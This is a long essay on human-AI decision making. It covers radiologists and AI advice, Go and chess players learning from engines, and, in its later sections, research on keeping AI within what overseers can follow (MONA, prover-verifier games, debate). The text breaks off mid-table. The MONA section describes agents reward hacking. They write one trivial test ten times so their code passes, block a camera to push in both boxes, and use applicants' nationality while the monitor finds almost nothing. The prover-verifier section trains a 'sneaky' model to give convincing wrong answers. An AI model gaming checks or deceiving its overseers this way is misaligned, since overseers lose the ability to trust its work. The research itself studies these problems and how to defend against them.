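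*Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, offers one reason. In its experiment, radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without an AI's prediction, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not seen. The researchers compared each assessment with a benchmark that used all the information.

Without the AI, the history helped radiologists most when it contained the most useful information. When they also had the AI's prediction, the relationship reversed, and they strayed furthest from the benchmark in those cases. They were still working, but they gave less attention to the history and stayed closer to the AI's prediction. This happened with both clear and ambiguous images, and among all but the most skilled groups of radiologists.

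Some of this is rational, because a doctor who gets better evidence from the image should give everything else less weight. Suppose the image and the history are equally precise, so each should get half the weight. If the AI doubles the precision of the evidence from the image, the history should get only a third, a fall of 17 percentage points. The researchers estimate that the history lost about 2.6 times as much of its value as this reasoning would justify. In this invented example, a fall 2.6 times as large would leave the history with a weight of about 7%.

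So a doctor can have the independent knowledge that complementarity requires and stop using it when the advice arrives. Theoretical models usually take the person's knowledge as fixed, but in this experiment the advice reduced what the person contributed. A more accurate prediction might reduce it further, because doctors would see even less reason to read the history. Radiologists might keep more of the history's value if they wrote down what it suggested before seeing the prediction, though that would need to be tested separately.

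Another way to protect independent judgment is to combine people's answers with the AI's after everyone has finished. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and language models gave for over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and models made different mistakes, which tended to cancel out. Adding one AI to a group of doctors improved the results, and so did adding doctors to a group of AIs.

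With the same knowledge, a group can decide better when its members vote independently than when they take one another's advice. Suppose two doctors and an AI answer a yes/no question, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If both doctors see the AI's answer first and adopt it, the group is right only 80% of the time, because there is really only one vote.

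A pooled answer doesn't much help a doctor who has to explain the diagnosis or treat the patient afterwards, and several doctors cost more than one. But the result shows that people can contribute more than the disappointing averages for advice suggest. According to MIT IDE's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025), the economist Alex Moehring, who gave AI to radiologists and fact-checkers with disappointing results, also treats the problem as one to fix.

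### Whether explanations help

In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explaining the AI's advice nor stating its confidence made a significant difference, though explanations are an obvious way to try to help people tell good advice from bad. The researchers suggested that their colleagues put less effort into such features.

The 2026 analysis seems more favorable to explanations, because people improved more over working alone when the generative AI explained itself than when it didn't. Generative AI can write out an argument, while many older programs could only highlight words or parts of an image, so the newer explanations may be better. But Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory. They tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways.

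Even a real effect of this kind would not show that explanations help people judge advice. In the earlier example, the program is right in 90% of cases and the person in 70%. If a fluent explanation persuades the person to follow the program in a random 80% of cases instead of a random half, their accuracy rises from 80% to 86% without any improvement in their judgment. With a program right in only 60% of cases, the same persuasion would lower their accuracy from 65% to 62%.

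This may be why the evidence on explanations has been hard to reconcile. Gu and colleagues note that explanations improved people's decisions in some earlier experiments, while in others people relied on explanations that were wrong. Persuasion alone could produce both results, depending on how good the program was. To find out whether an explanation improves judgment, an experimenter has to look separately at the cases where the advice is wrong. In those cases, a useful explanation should make people reject the advice more often, whereas a merely persuasive one will make them accept it more often.

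Explanations are most likely to pass this test when they let the person check the answer easily, as the highlighted path through Fok and Weld's maze does. Strategic recommendations rarely come with such an easy check. An engine can show the continuation it expects, but the player must still search to find out whether the opponent has a better reply.

### The case for letting the machine decide

Designers of AI advice tend to treat these results as a reason to improve the advice, but where the machine is much better than the person, they are also a reason to let the machine decide alone. In the 2024 analysis, when the AI was better than the people working with it, they did about half a standard deviation worse together than the AI did alone. On the researchers' measures, the simplest improvement would have been to use the AI's answer.

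The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* supports the same point. Language models predicted which venture in each of 870 pairs would raise more money, and the researchers compared them with 346 managers and three investors. The best people picked the right venture in about three of five comparisons, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so in almost four of five. Combining people's judgments with the model's gave less accurate predictions than the model made alone, which the researchers call an "augmentation trap". Google has since released much stronger models, so people would probably have even less to add today.

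Pooling hurt here but helped in the medical cases. Both can happen because the effect of averaging two estimates depends on how much their accuracy differs. If their errors are unrelated, the plain average is more accurate than the better estimate only if the variance of the weaker one's error is less than three times that of the stronger one's. Beyond that, the weaker estimate can still help if it is given a small enough weight, but someone has to know what weight to use, and the best weight approaches zero as the gap widens.

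Overriding a machine successfully also gets harder as the machine improves. For a yes/no question, an override helps only when the person is right and the machine is wrong. The people who judged hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, and the program was right 73% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, a person would be right in about 31% of their disagreements with the program. To do better than the program, the person would have to be right in more than half of the cases they chose to override. Against a program that is right 95% of the time, the same person would be right in only 6% of disagreements, and would have to tell those few cases from the many in which the machine only looks wrong.

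An experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua seems to show a better AI making a worse adviser. He asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications for mathematical ability. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes the writer Ethan Mollick's account, in which recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a poorer AI or none. People often cite this as a warning that excellent AI makes its users careless, but Collins asks in his subtitle whether things go better when the human is asleep at the wheel. The answer depends on how well the AI would do without a recruiter. If it would beat even alert recruiters, there is little reason to want a worse AI just to keep them alert.

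But people can outperform a stronger machine when they have its help. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires. The AI was much better at the game than they were. It narrowed the options to a short list, from which the person had to choose. People who played this way did about 30% better than people on their own, and over 2% better than the AI alone.

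A list of one option would leave the decision to the machine, and a list of every option would leave it to the person. The researchers' system learns from experience how much freedom to allow between those extremes. A person who chooses from a good short list can't make the worst mistakes, but can still use what they notice and the AI misses. They also don't have to decide whether to trust a single recommendation. The gain over the AI was small, and a stronger AI might have erased it. But each decision in the game affected the next, so this experiment is closer to strategy than most of those in the meta-analyses.

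The person and the AI can also divide the work. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis gave them separate parts of a task in advance. On average, the pairs did better than the better of the two working alone, but the difference could have been due to chance. In the larger 2026 analysis, experiments with some division of labour had better results on both comparisons. This finding is also exploratory, but it fits the argument for partial automation, in which the machine decides alone where it is clearly better and the person decides the rest.

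The case for automation also depends on the experiment's score covering everything that matters. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person may have to stay in charge for legal, ethical or safety reasons, or because the AI's aims don't match human values. The advice should then be judged against the person working alone, and people usually do better with it than without it.

The machine also cannot take over when the person has to live with the consequences of its choice or continue without it. The chess results are the least likely to change with better models, because engines were already far stronger than everyone in the experiments.

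## Whether people learn to understand superhuman play

Most people in these experiments had no more than a few hours with a machine's advice, but professional Go players have had ten years. If they now understand the kind of move that once baffled them, a machine that is a poor adviser today could become a better one as its users learn. Players who have only learned to repeat the machine's moves will be just as baffled when it plays something new.

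A person who studies a stronger player can learn to copy moves, develop sound intuition, or learn to explain why a move is good. These are separate abilities, and it takes different tests to detect them.

| Outcome | What the person can do | A test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying | Repeat the machine's move in a familiar position | Change a detail that makes the move bad, and see whether they still play it |
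| Intuition | Choose well in unfamiliar positions | Give them new positions and no help |
| Explanation | Say why the move is good | Ask them when it would stop being good |

A player can have any of these without the others. For example, someone who sees which moves the machine expects to follow may explain a move convincingly but still fail to spot the next similar one.

### Better openings

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. KataGo chose its own move in every position and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. The researchers defined decision quality as

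100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move).

A player who chooses KataGo's move scores 100, and one who gives up five percentage points scores 95.

To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move that made each game different from every earlier game in the database. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game that became new at move 10 scores 50.

Go players' decision quality changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose. The first move in each game that departed from all earlier games improved by about 1.1 points on average, and all other moves improved by 0.6. The gap between these new moves and the better-scoring others shrank from 0.6 points before 2016 to 0.1 afterwards. Novelty had declined slowly for decades because each year's games used up more of the possible openings. It rose sharply after 2016, as players left known sequences earlier.

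Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.6 percentage points a move would add up to about 18 points by move 60 against an opponent who still played as before. That figure assumes both players then continue as well as KataGo, which no human does.

### Seeing the moves and seeing the alternatives

Players could replay AlphaGo's March 2016 games against Lee Sedol, and in May 2017 DeepMind released 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself. These records showed AlphaGo's moves but not the alternatives it had rejected. In October 2017, programmers released Leela Zero, an open program that anyone could run, and analysis tools soon followed. For any position, these tools showed the program's candidate moves, its estimated win rate for each, and its predicted continuation. Players could enter their own games, try a different move and see how the program would respond.

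*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) compared these two periods, using Leela Zero to rate 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. On average, a move lost about 3.5 percentage points of estimated win probability compared with the program's choice. This loss hardly changed in the 19 months when only AlphaGo's moves were public, but it fell markedly after the open programs appeared. Clear improvement came only in the first 50 moves of a game, with none between moves 51 and 140.

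The researchers also compared players doing South Korea's compulsory military service with other players. Serving players could enter at most one tournament a month and had little time or computing power for studying with AI. Their moves did not improve. After the open programs appeared, other players' losses fell by 0.28 percentage points per move relative to those of serving players. When only AlphaGo's moves were public, the relative fall was 0.08 points, which could easily be chance. Military service alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the moves of players who served in 2015, before any of these programs, did not get significantly worse.

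Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned from the AI's reasoning, not just its actions. But the tools showed a win rate and a list of expected moves, which hardly amount to reasoning. Players could also use the tools to analyse any position, so even a player who only wanted to memorise good moves would have gained far more from them than from a limited set of AlphaGo's games. Players in the army also missed conversations with colleagues who had been studying with AI. The comparison is good evidence that access to the tools helped, but it doesn't show whether players understood what they had learned.

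### The case that players only memorised

Shin, Kim and colleagues tested in 2023 whether memorisation could explain the better openings. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's first choice, and when the researchers removed these, the rest had still improved. Players also replied better to opponents who had departed from KataGo's choice. They improved in moves 21 to 50 as well, although 99% of games are new by move 21. The researchers concluded that memorisation could not fully explain the improvement.

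The competitive Go player tuesdaybornwhale, in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, thinks these tests are based on a mistaken view of how people memorise Go. Unlike chess players, who memorise whole positions, Go players memorise local sequences for each corner and side, called *joseki*, which hardly affect one another early in the game. A board can therefore be new as a whole while every part of it is familiar. In one of the player's own practice games, the position became new at move 7, but every move by either side through move 36 was one the player had memorised for that part of the board.

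The same point weakens the other tests. Early in a game, KataGo often rates more than ten moves almost equally, and strong players know many of them. Someone who plays KataGo's third choice, or answers an opponent who does, may still be relying on memory.

tuesdaybornwhale also argues that the gains are in the wrong place. A typical game lasts about 240 moves, and the player usually has only five to ten real decisions to make before move 60. Games are mostly decided later, where the data show no improvement.

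The gain looks small when converted into points on the board. On an empty board, the player's computer gives White a 60% chance of winning with 7.5 points of compensation and 44% with 6.5, so one point changes White's chance by about 16 percentage points. At that rate, the improvement of 18 percentage points over the opening is worth little more than one point of territory.

Professionals lose much more than that later in the game. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, used KataGo to rate moves in professional games since 2016, stopping once one side had a 90% chance of winning. Players made almost no errors of three points or more in the first 40 moves, but they made them on about 5–10% of moves between moves 80 and 150. Each player makes 35 of those 70 moves, so each makes roughly two or three such errors.

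The lack of measured improvement after move 50 is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because a mistake lowers a player's win rate more in a close game than in one that is nearly decided. A player with a 10% chance of winning can't lose more than ten percentage points, however bad the move. If both players now handle the opening better, more games will still be close in the middle, and the same mistake will lower the win rate more. Professionals could then be losing fewer points of score per move in the middle game without any improvement in their measured win-rate losses. To find out, researchers would have to measure errors in points of score and compare equally close and equally difficult positions from before and after 2016.

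Good memorisation may also include some judgment, because a player has to choose which local sequence suits the rest of the board and when to leave it unfinished. In an interview with Lantz in *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse says the real lesson from AI about openings is that any familiar sequence may be worth interrupting if something elsewhere on the board matters more. He thinks top players now rely less on long memorised sequences and more on principles. If he is right, players have learned something from AI that they couldn't have learned by copying alone.

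### More complicated games

Cerioli and colleagues offer evidence that professional play has changed beyond the opening. They studied games from 1980 to 2026 and measured what they call *strategic tension*, which is high when many groups of stones and open areas depend on one another, so that one move can affect several of them.

They use KataGo to estimate which player will end up owning each point. They add a stone at a random empty point and record how the estimates change. Two areas have a strong link if their estimates tend to shift together, after adjusting for distance, the size of open areas and how many empty points each group touches. The tension of the position is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, a number that grows when many strong links connect the same areas.

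Professional games since 2016 have had more tension than those of 2000–2015 throughout the first 200 moves. Players therefore seem to leave more situations unresolved, as engines do, well after the opening. This suggests that AI changed more than their memorised openings, although a new opening can also lead to a complicated middle game that the players didn't plan.

The study doesn't show that professionals now play better. Tension doesn't measure strength, since random moves produce more of it than expert play does, and among amateurs it falls as players improve. Cerioli and colleagues compare recent professionals' errors with those of engines, but not with those of earlier professionals. Players may therefore have copied a more complicated style without getting better at handling it.

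The timing also makes it hard to credit AlphaGo with the whole change. Tension was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise around 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and has stayed high since. The rise began soon after early search programs such as Crazy Stone appeared, but professionals had little reason to imitate programs much weaker than themselves.

### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap. He resigned the first game after 245 moves, according to Korean journalist 이 (2026) in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*. He won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

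With this handicap, Black puts two stones on the board before White's first move, and White gets only half a point of compensation instead of the usual 7.5. Morse estimates that the handicap is worth about 18 points at the start, so Shin Jin-seo could win without outplaying KataGo if he lost fewer than that over the whole game. He lost about 13 or 14 in the second game and about seven in the third.

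He had other advantages. He had five hours of thinking time and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo also has a handicap mode, in which it takes risks that would fail against an equal opponent but may work against a weaker one. Morse believes the organisers left this mode off. The organisers plan to give KataGo more of its strength in future matches.

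The result was still impressive. Morse says that FineArt, another top program, wins roughly 90% of casual online games against professionals with the same handicap. A player with a 10% chance in each game would win at least two out of three only about 3% of the time. But those online games allow one minute per move, so they are a poor guide to what the best player in the world can do in five hours. The match doesn't show that humans have caught up. Even a performance like the one in the third game would probably have lost without a handicap, and Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) says that people can no longer compete with top AI on level terms.

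The score doesn't show how much Shin Jin-seo owed to studying with AI. Lee Sedol never played AlphaGo with a two-stone handicap, so there is no earlier result to compare, and Shin might have been exceptional in any era. How he won is more informative than the score.

In the second game he chose the "flying knife", a long and complicated joseki that fills a large part of the board, to leave KataGo less room to catch up. Morse says he had memorised the correct replies from KataGo. The plan was his own, though, and it depended on having a lead to protect. KataGo's evaluations don't account for what an opponent has memorised, so they would have rated the sequence as hard for him.

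Shin Jin-seo couldn't rely on memory for the whole game. In the middle, KataGo started a dangerous fight, and he said afterwards that at one point he thought he was losing. He calmed down and found the right move. This is good evidence that he can play well in an unfamiliar position, but he may have learned to do so by playing against people.

Morse thinks he often gave up a little of his lead on purpose in the third game to simplify the position. An engine counts each such move as a loss, but it can be the better choice for the person who has to play the next move. He was doing for himself what Hamade and colleagues' chess programs did for Maia.

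The first game shows how a wrong explanation of a move can hurt a player, perhaps more than having no explanation. Shin Jin-seo has said that KataGo's strange third move upset him. According to Morse, he took it as a sign that KataGo was trying to exploit him instead of playing the best moves. He became too defensive, then felt he had to attack, and lost the fight that followed.

Morse believes that Shin Jin-seo calculated at least as well as KataGo in all three games and that KataGo's advantage was in judging which of the resulting positions was better. If so, ten years of study have not taught even the best human to judge positions as well as KataGo. But Shin has enough judgment of his own to disagree with it, and in commentaries on his games he sometimes calls one of its recommendations a mistake and gives the move he thinks is correct. An overseer would need that ability and a way to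 find out whether the disagreement was justified.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Go players had to work out for themselves what the engines were doing. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find concepts in an engine and teach them directly to people. They used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself.

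Before AlphaZero's network suggests a move, it turns the position into thousands of internal numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that distinguish the plans AlphaZero prefers from those it rejects. They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these were likely to involve ideas it had learned late in training.

For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and several worse lines from the same search. They then looked for a list of weights, *v*, with as many zeros as possible, such that

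*v* · *z*(preferred line at step *t*) ≥ *v* · *z*(worse line at step *t*)

at every step *t*. Here *z* is the list of internal numbers, and the dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. If the weights happened to measure how much space White controls, this would mean that AlphaZero preferred the line that gave White more space at each step. (When a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality points the other way.) The method finds the weights but doesn't attach a name to them, so people have to work out what the concept is.

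Many of these candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the finished program's move in positions involving the concept. They trained this version on some of those positions and tested it on others. The concept passed only if the earlier version improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.

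The second filter was for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's internal values for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and 17,184 from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from the patterns in human games. This removed another 27.1%, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. A concept that passed this test was more typical of AlphaZero's play than of human play, but people may still have known parts of it.

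Four of the world's best players then took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. For each of three or four concepts, they tried to find the best move in four example positions. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and expected continuations for the same positions, without explanation in words. Finally, they tried new positions involving the same concepts. The paper gives their scores anonymously.

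| Grandmaster | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The first three grandmasters had 12 positions in each test and the fourth had 16, so together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The fourth improved by a single position. Since the second test used new positions, copying can't explain the improvement. But no comparison group took both tests without the lesson, so the second set might have been easier, or the players might have realised that natural-looking moves were usually wrong.

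One example suggests they learned more than that. In one position, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, to provoke a pawn advance, and then retreated it to that square. The advanced pawn left Black's king weaker, which made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. Once the grandmaster saw the continuation, they explained clearly why provoking the pawn was useful. The grandmaster had found none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four positions for this concept, but found two in the next four.

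Another grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a first-round position but missed part of the plan behind it. In a later position involving the same concept, AlphaZero advanced a pawn to gain space instead of taking a chance to win back material. The grandmaster considered the advance but rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move that kept the extra material. In AlphaZero's evaluation, the rook would be badly placed there. The grandmaster had seen the relevant moves but judged the resulting position differently. Morse describes Shin Jin-seo's difficulty against KataGo in the same way.

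The scores count every departure from AlphaZero's move as a failure, although some were sensible. Schut and colleagues observe that AlphaZero has no preference for quick wins or simple positions, because it learned by playing an opponent that could calculate as well as it could. In some of the test positions, the grandmasters chose a safer or simpler move instead. A long, complicated win may be objectively best but a practical mistake for a tired player who is short of time. A grandmaster who rejects AlphaZero's move for that reason may still understand it. Other grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments and then chose something else, so scoring only the final move can also miss learning.

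### Time and feedback

The grandmasters learned from very few examples, but they already had most of the skills they needed. The Go teacher antti (2020), in *How should we learn from the AI?*, describes expertise as a large collection of small skills, such as knowing particular shapes and when to check whether a tactic works. Someone without that collection would probably learn much less from four positions and AlphaZero's analysis. Even these four players missed more than half of the positions after the lesson.

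Professional Go players improved gradually over more than two years after the open programs appeared, and they could ask the programs as many questions as they liked. Morse says that when he studies, he forms a theory that a different move would be worth half a point more, tries the move on KataGo, finds that it loses three points, and revises the theory. He can guess wrong without penalty. KataGo's developer credits this kind of practice for any intuition professionals now have about move 37. It requires the player to guess before looking at the answer. Morse warns that people who look first never form their own question, which may also be why the chess students with an answer button learned less.

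A doctor who has to decide about an unusual treatment tonight can't work this way. They have one patient, can't try both options, and may not know for months whether the decision was right. The system can show them its forecast for the treatment, but if it has misjudged the case, the forecast will probably be wrong too, just as AlphaGo was wrongly confident at move 79.

No amount of practice with a machine can give a person better feedback than the machine can provide. People had been studying with KataGo for years when researchers trained another program to beat it and discovered that KataGo badly misjudged certain encircled groups. Its developers have since trained it on such positions. A player who had learned only from KataGo's scores would have had no reason to doubt them in those positions, and an overseer trained the same way could share the blind spots of the system they were supposed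 to check.

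## Experiments in training AI to stay within what an overseer can follow

If people can't learn to follow a machine's best strategies, developers can instead train the machine to use only strategies that people can follow. This restriction needs some justification, because it rules out good strategies along with bad ones, and AlphaGo did very well without it.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that Go is a special case. The rules settle who has won, so AlphaGo's training rewarded exactly what its developers wanted. A strange move that raised its chance of winning was a good move, whatever professionals thought of it. Most tasks have no such reliable score. A company might reward an agent for profit or for customers' ratings of its answers, and the agent could raise either in ways the company would hate. If the agent earns a high reward by doing something baffling,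 it may have found an excellent strategy that people had missed, or a mistake in the reward. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that people can always tell which, or even notice that they need to ask.

Training for high reward makes strategies that exploit scoring errors more common than they would be by chance. Suppose an agent tries 10,000 strategies that no human would think of. Five are brilliant, and 20 earn a high reward only because of an error in the scoring. If training keeps only these 25, a surviving strategy has a 20% chance of being brilliant. Go has no scoring errors to exploit, so only the five brilliant strategies would survive.

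### Learning one step at a time

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. Ordinarily it learns to choose actions that maximise all the reward still to come:

*r*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + γ *r*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + γ² *r*(*s*₃, *a*₃) + …

Here *r* is the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and γ, which is at most 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Because later rewards count towards earlier actions, a program can learn a move that brings no benefit until 50 moves later. It can also learn to prepare a trick several steps ahead. Farquhar and colleagues call this *multi-step reward hacking*, where two or more steps together earn a reward the designers didn't intend and no single step would be enough alone.

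They call their remedy Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Each action now counts only for

*r*(*s*, *a*) + *A*(*s*, *a*),

where *r* is the immediate reward and *A* is the overseer's approval, a rating of how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but the training rewards foresight only when it comes from the overseer. In other words, the agent has a reason to learn only strategies that are comprehensible to the overseer.

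The overseer can discourage a trick without recognising it. A step that makes sense only as preparation for the trick looks pointless to someone who doesn't know about it, so the overseer doesn't approve it, and the payoff comes too late to count towards the step's reward. The overseer also doesn't have to invent the plan, and judging whether a step helps is usually easier than thinking of it.

However, the overseer must give approval without seeing how things turn out, because otherwise later rewards influence the agent again through the approval. This happened in an experiment where an agent summarised invented loan applications, then accepted or rejected them using only its own summaries. A monitor penalised any discussion of the applicant's nationality. Each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one. The other information gave the right answer 70% of the time, so the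 best possible average score without using nationality was 0.4.

With ordinary training, the agent scored higher than that, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. With MONA, it scored about 0.4. But when approval for a summary was based on the result of another model's decision instead of a prediction, the agent went back to using nationality.

### Code, tests and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, for their main experiment with a language model. They trained it on 649 short programming problems and kept 500 for evaluation. Because the model was already good at such problems, they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave it room to improve.

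The agent first wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the expected output. Another copy of the model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The agent then wrote a program and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length.

An invented example shows why this reward is flawed. Suppose the agent's program passes 60% of a varied set of tests and 100% of a set that repeats one easy test. Both sets are correct, so each earns 0.1 for the tests themselves.

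| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | Credit for writing the tests, MONA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Varied | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| One easy test, repeated | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents were writing better programs, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. One program had to capitalise the first and last letter of every word in a text, but none of the ordinary agent's tests contained more than one word. After about 500 steps, it typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When it had to write a program to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged.

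The agent trained with MONA received the same rewards for each step. It earned less in total, but its programs did better on tests it had never seen. As the table shows, though, MONA gives no extra credit for varied tests. MONA seems to have worked because the model already wrote reasonable tests and training didn't push it to stop.

The camera experiment takes place on a four-by-four grid, where an agent can push two boxes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole. The agent gets one point for each box, loses 0.01 points per step and has at most 50 steps. The game ends when a camera detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push in both. If the intended solution takes six steps and the trick takes 20, the intended solution scores 0.94 points and the trick scores 1.80.

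In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reports final figures from the original team's released data and the best result from his own short trials.

| Training | Intended solution | Trick |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA, approval calculated from a correct solution | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| MONA, approval learned from examples (short trial) | 11.9% | 0.0% |

An agent that always used the trick at the start of training also stopped using it under MONA. But the 99.9% comes from very favourable conditions. The researchers calculated the approval with a program that already solved the task in the intended way, so the overseer knew the answer from the start. When they added random errors to the approval, one-step agents solved the task less reliably. Counting rewards from a few more steps could improve performance, but if too many steps counted, the agent learned the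 trick. In this small world the researchers could find a safe number of steps, but in practice nobody would know how many steps a trick needs.

### What MONA leaves unsolved

MONA doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step. A chatbot that learns to agree with its users earns a high rating for each answer separately, so training it to look only one step ahead doesn't remove the incentive. The agent also still gains by making each action look good to the overseer, so MONA will reward persuasive actions as well as good ones if the overseer can't tell them apart. MONA also doesn't address goals a model acquired elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues note that if developers give a model a "character", it may pursue tricks that this training never rewarded.

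Heath, an independent researcher, tested approval from simple learned models, since real overseers have no perfect solution to consult. The agent never used the trick in his trials, but it hardly ever solved the task either. He points out that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat. He used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each version once. The result is therefore weak evidence about how MONA would work with a learned overseer and enough training. He also confirmed the original figures, but he relied on the original team's released results, so this wasn't a full replication.

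Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA has a drawback even when it works. It keeps the agent from learning any strategy that people can't follow, whether harmful or excellent. They say that move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve this way, because its foresight surprised people. If AlphaGo had been trained on the approval of professionals in 2016, they would have rated the move poorly.

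How much performance this training gives up depends on who the overseer is. KataGo rates move 37 highly, so a player trained on KataGo's ratings today could learn it. The paper discusses delegating oversight in this way, for instance to a prediction market or a team of researchers. The person in charge then has to trust the delegate instead of the agent, which is an improvement only if the delegate is easier to check or has a better record.

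In their 2025 paper, the researchers advised against using MONA on the AI systems of the time. Those systems could do only limited harm, and developers could still detect and correct most bad behaviour, so more monitoring was the better remedy. The researchers recommended MONA only where even a low rate of disguised failures would be intolerable, and as preparation for much stronger systems.

### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

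MONA restricts what an agent does, but an overseer can also get lost because of how a model presents a correct answer. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI language model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions became long and then largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution were slower and less accurate than they were with solutions the model wrote before this training.

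The researchers then trained the model in a game. A *prover* writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the *verifier*, scores how likely each is to be correct. For each problem, the researchers tell the prover either to be helpful and give the right answer, or to be sneaky and give a wrong answer that looks right.

In each round, the verifier first learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones to the same problem, using solutions from earlier rounds. Then the prover learns to write solutions that the verifier scores highly. A solution that scores below average gets a reward of −1. For any other solution, the reward is its margin above the average if the answer fits the prover's assigned role, and minus that margin if it doesn't. The next verifier trains on the sneaky prover's most convincing incorrect solutions, so the helpful prover then has to write solutions that convince a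 verifier that is harder to fool.

Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover became more accurate. People also judged the prover's solutions faster and more accurately than in earlier rounds. By the end, they could check its solutions as well as those it had written before this training, though it now solved many more problems. The prover had been trained only against a small language model, so the result suggests that a weak program can stand in for human checkers, much as Maia stood in for human chess players.

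The verifier had to be weaker than the prover, but not too weak. The method worked when the verifier was trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. When the two models were the same size, the prover solved problems well but wrote solutions that were hard to follow. The researchers suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, but they say poorly chosen training settings might also explain these failures.

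The game needed problems with known answers, because training the prover and the verifier required knowing which solutions were wrong. Often nobody knows whether a strategic move was right until long afterwards.

### Debate before a weaker judge

A judge who can't find the flaw in an argument may still recognise it when someone else points it out. Debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, relies on this. Two AI systems of equal ability argue for different answers, and a weaker judge, a person or another model, decides between them. The researchers hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose, so that the truthful side would usually win.

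Early experiments with debate had mixed results. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), short debates did not help people with a reading-comprehension test, but later debates helped when the debaters could quote from a text the judge had not seen. When the judge had the same information, debate often gave little advantage over letting the judge answer directly.

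In the researchers' own experiment, 507 people judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological subjects. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or merely supported exploratory research. Each person chose an answer, read some arguments and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments, and each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. In a comparison condition, people questioned a single adviser, which argued for the true answer half the time and the false one the other half. The researchers also tested several AI judges.

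| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
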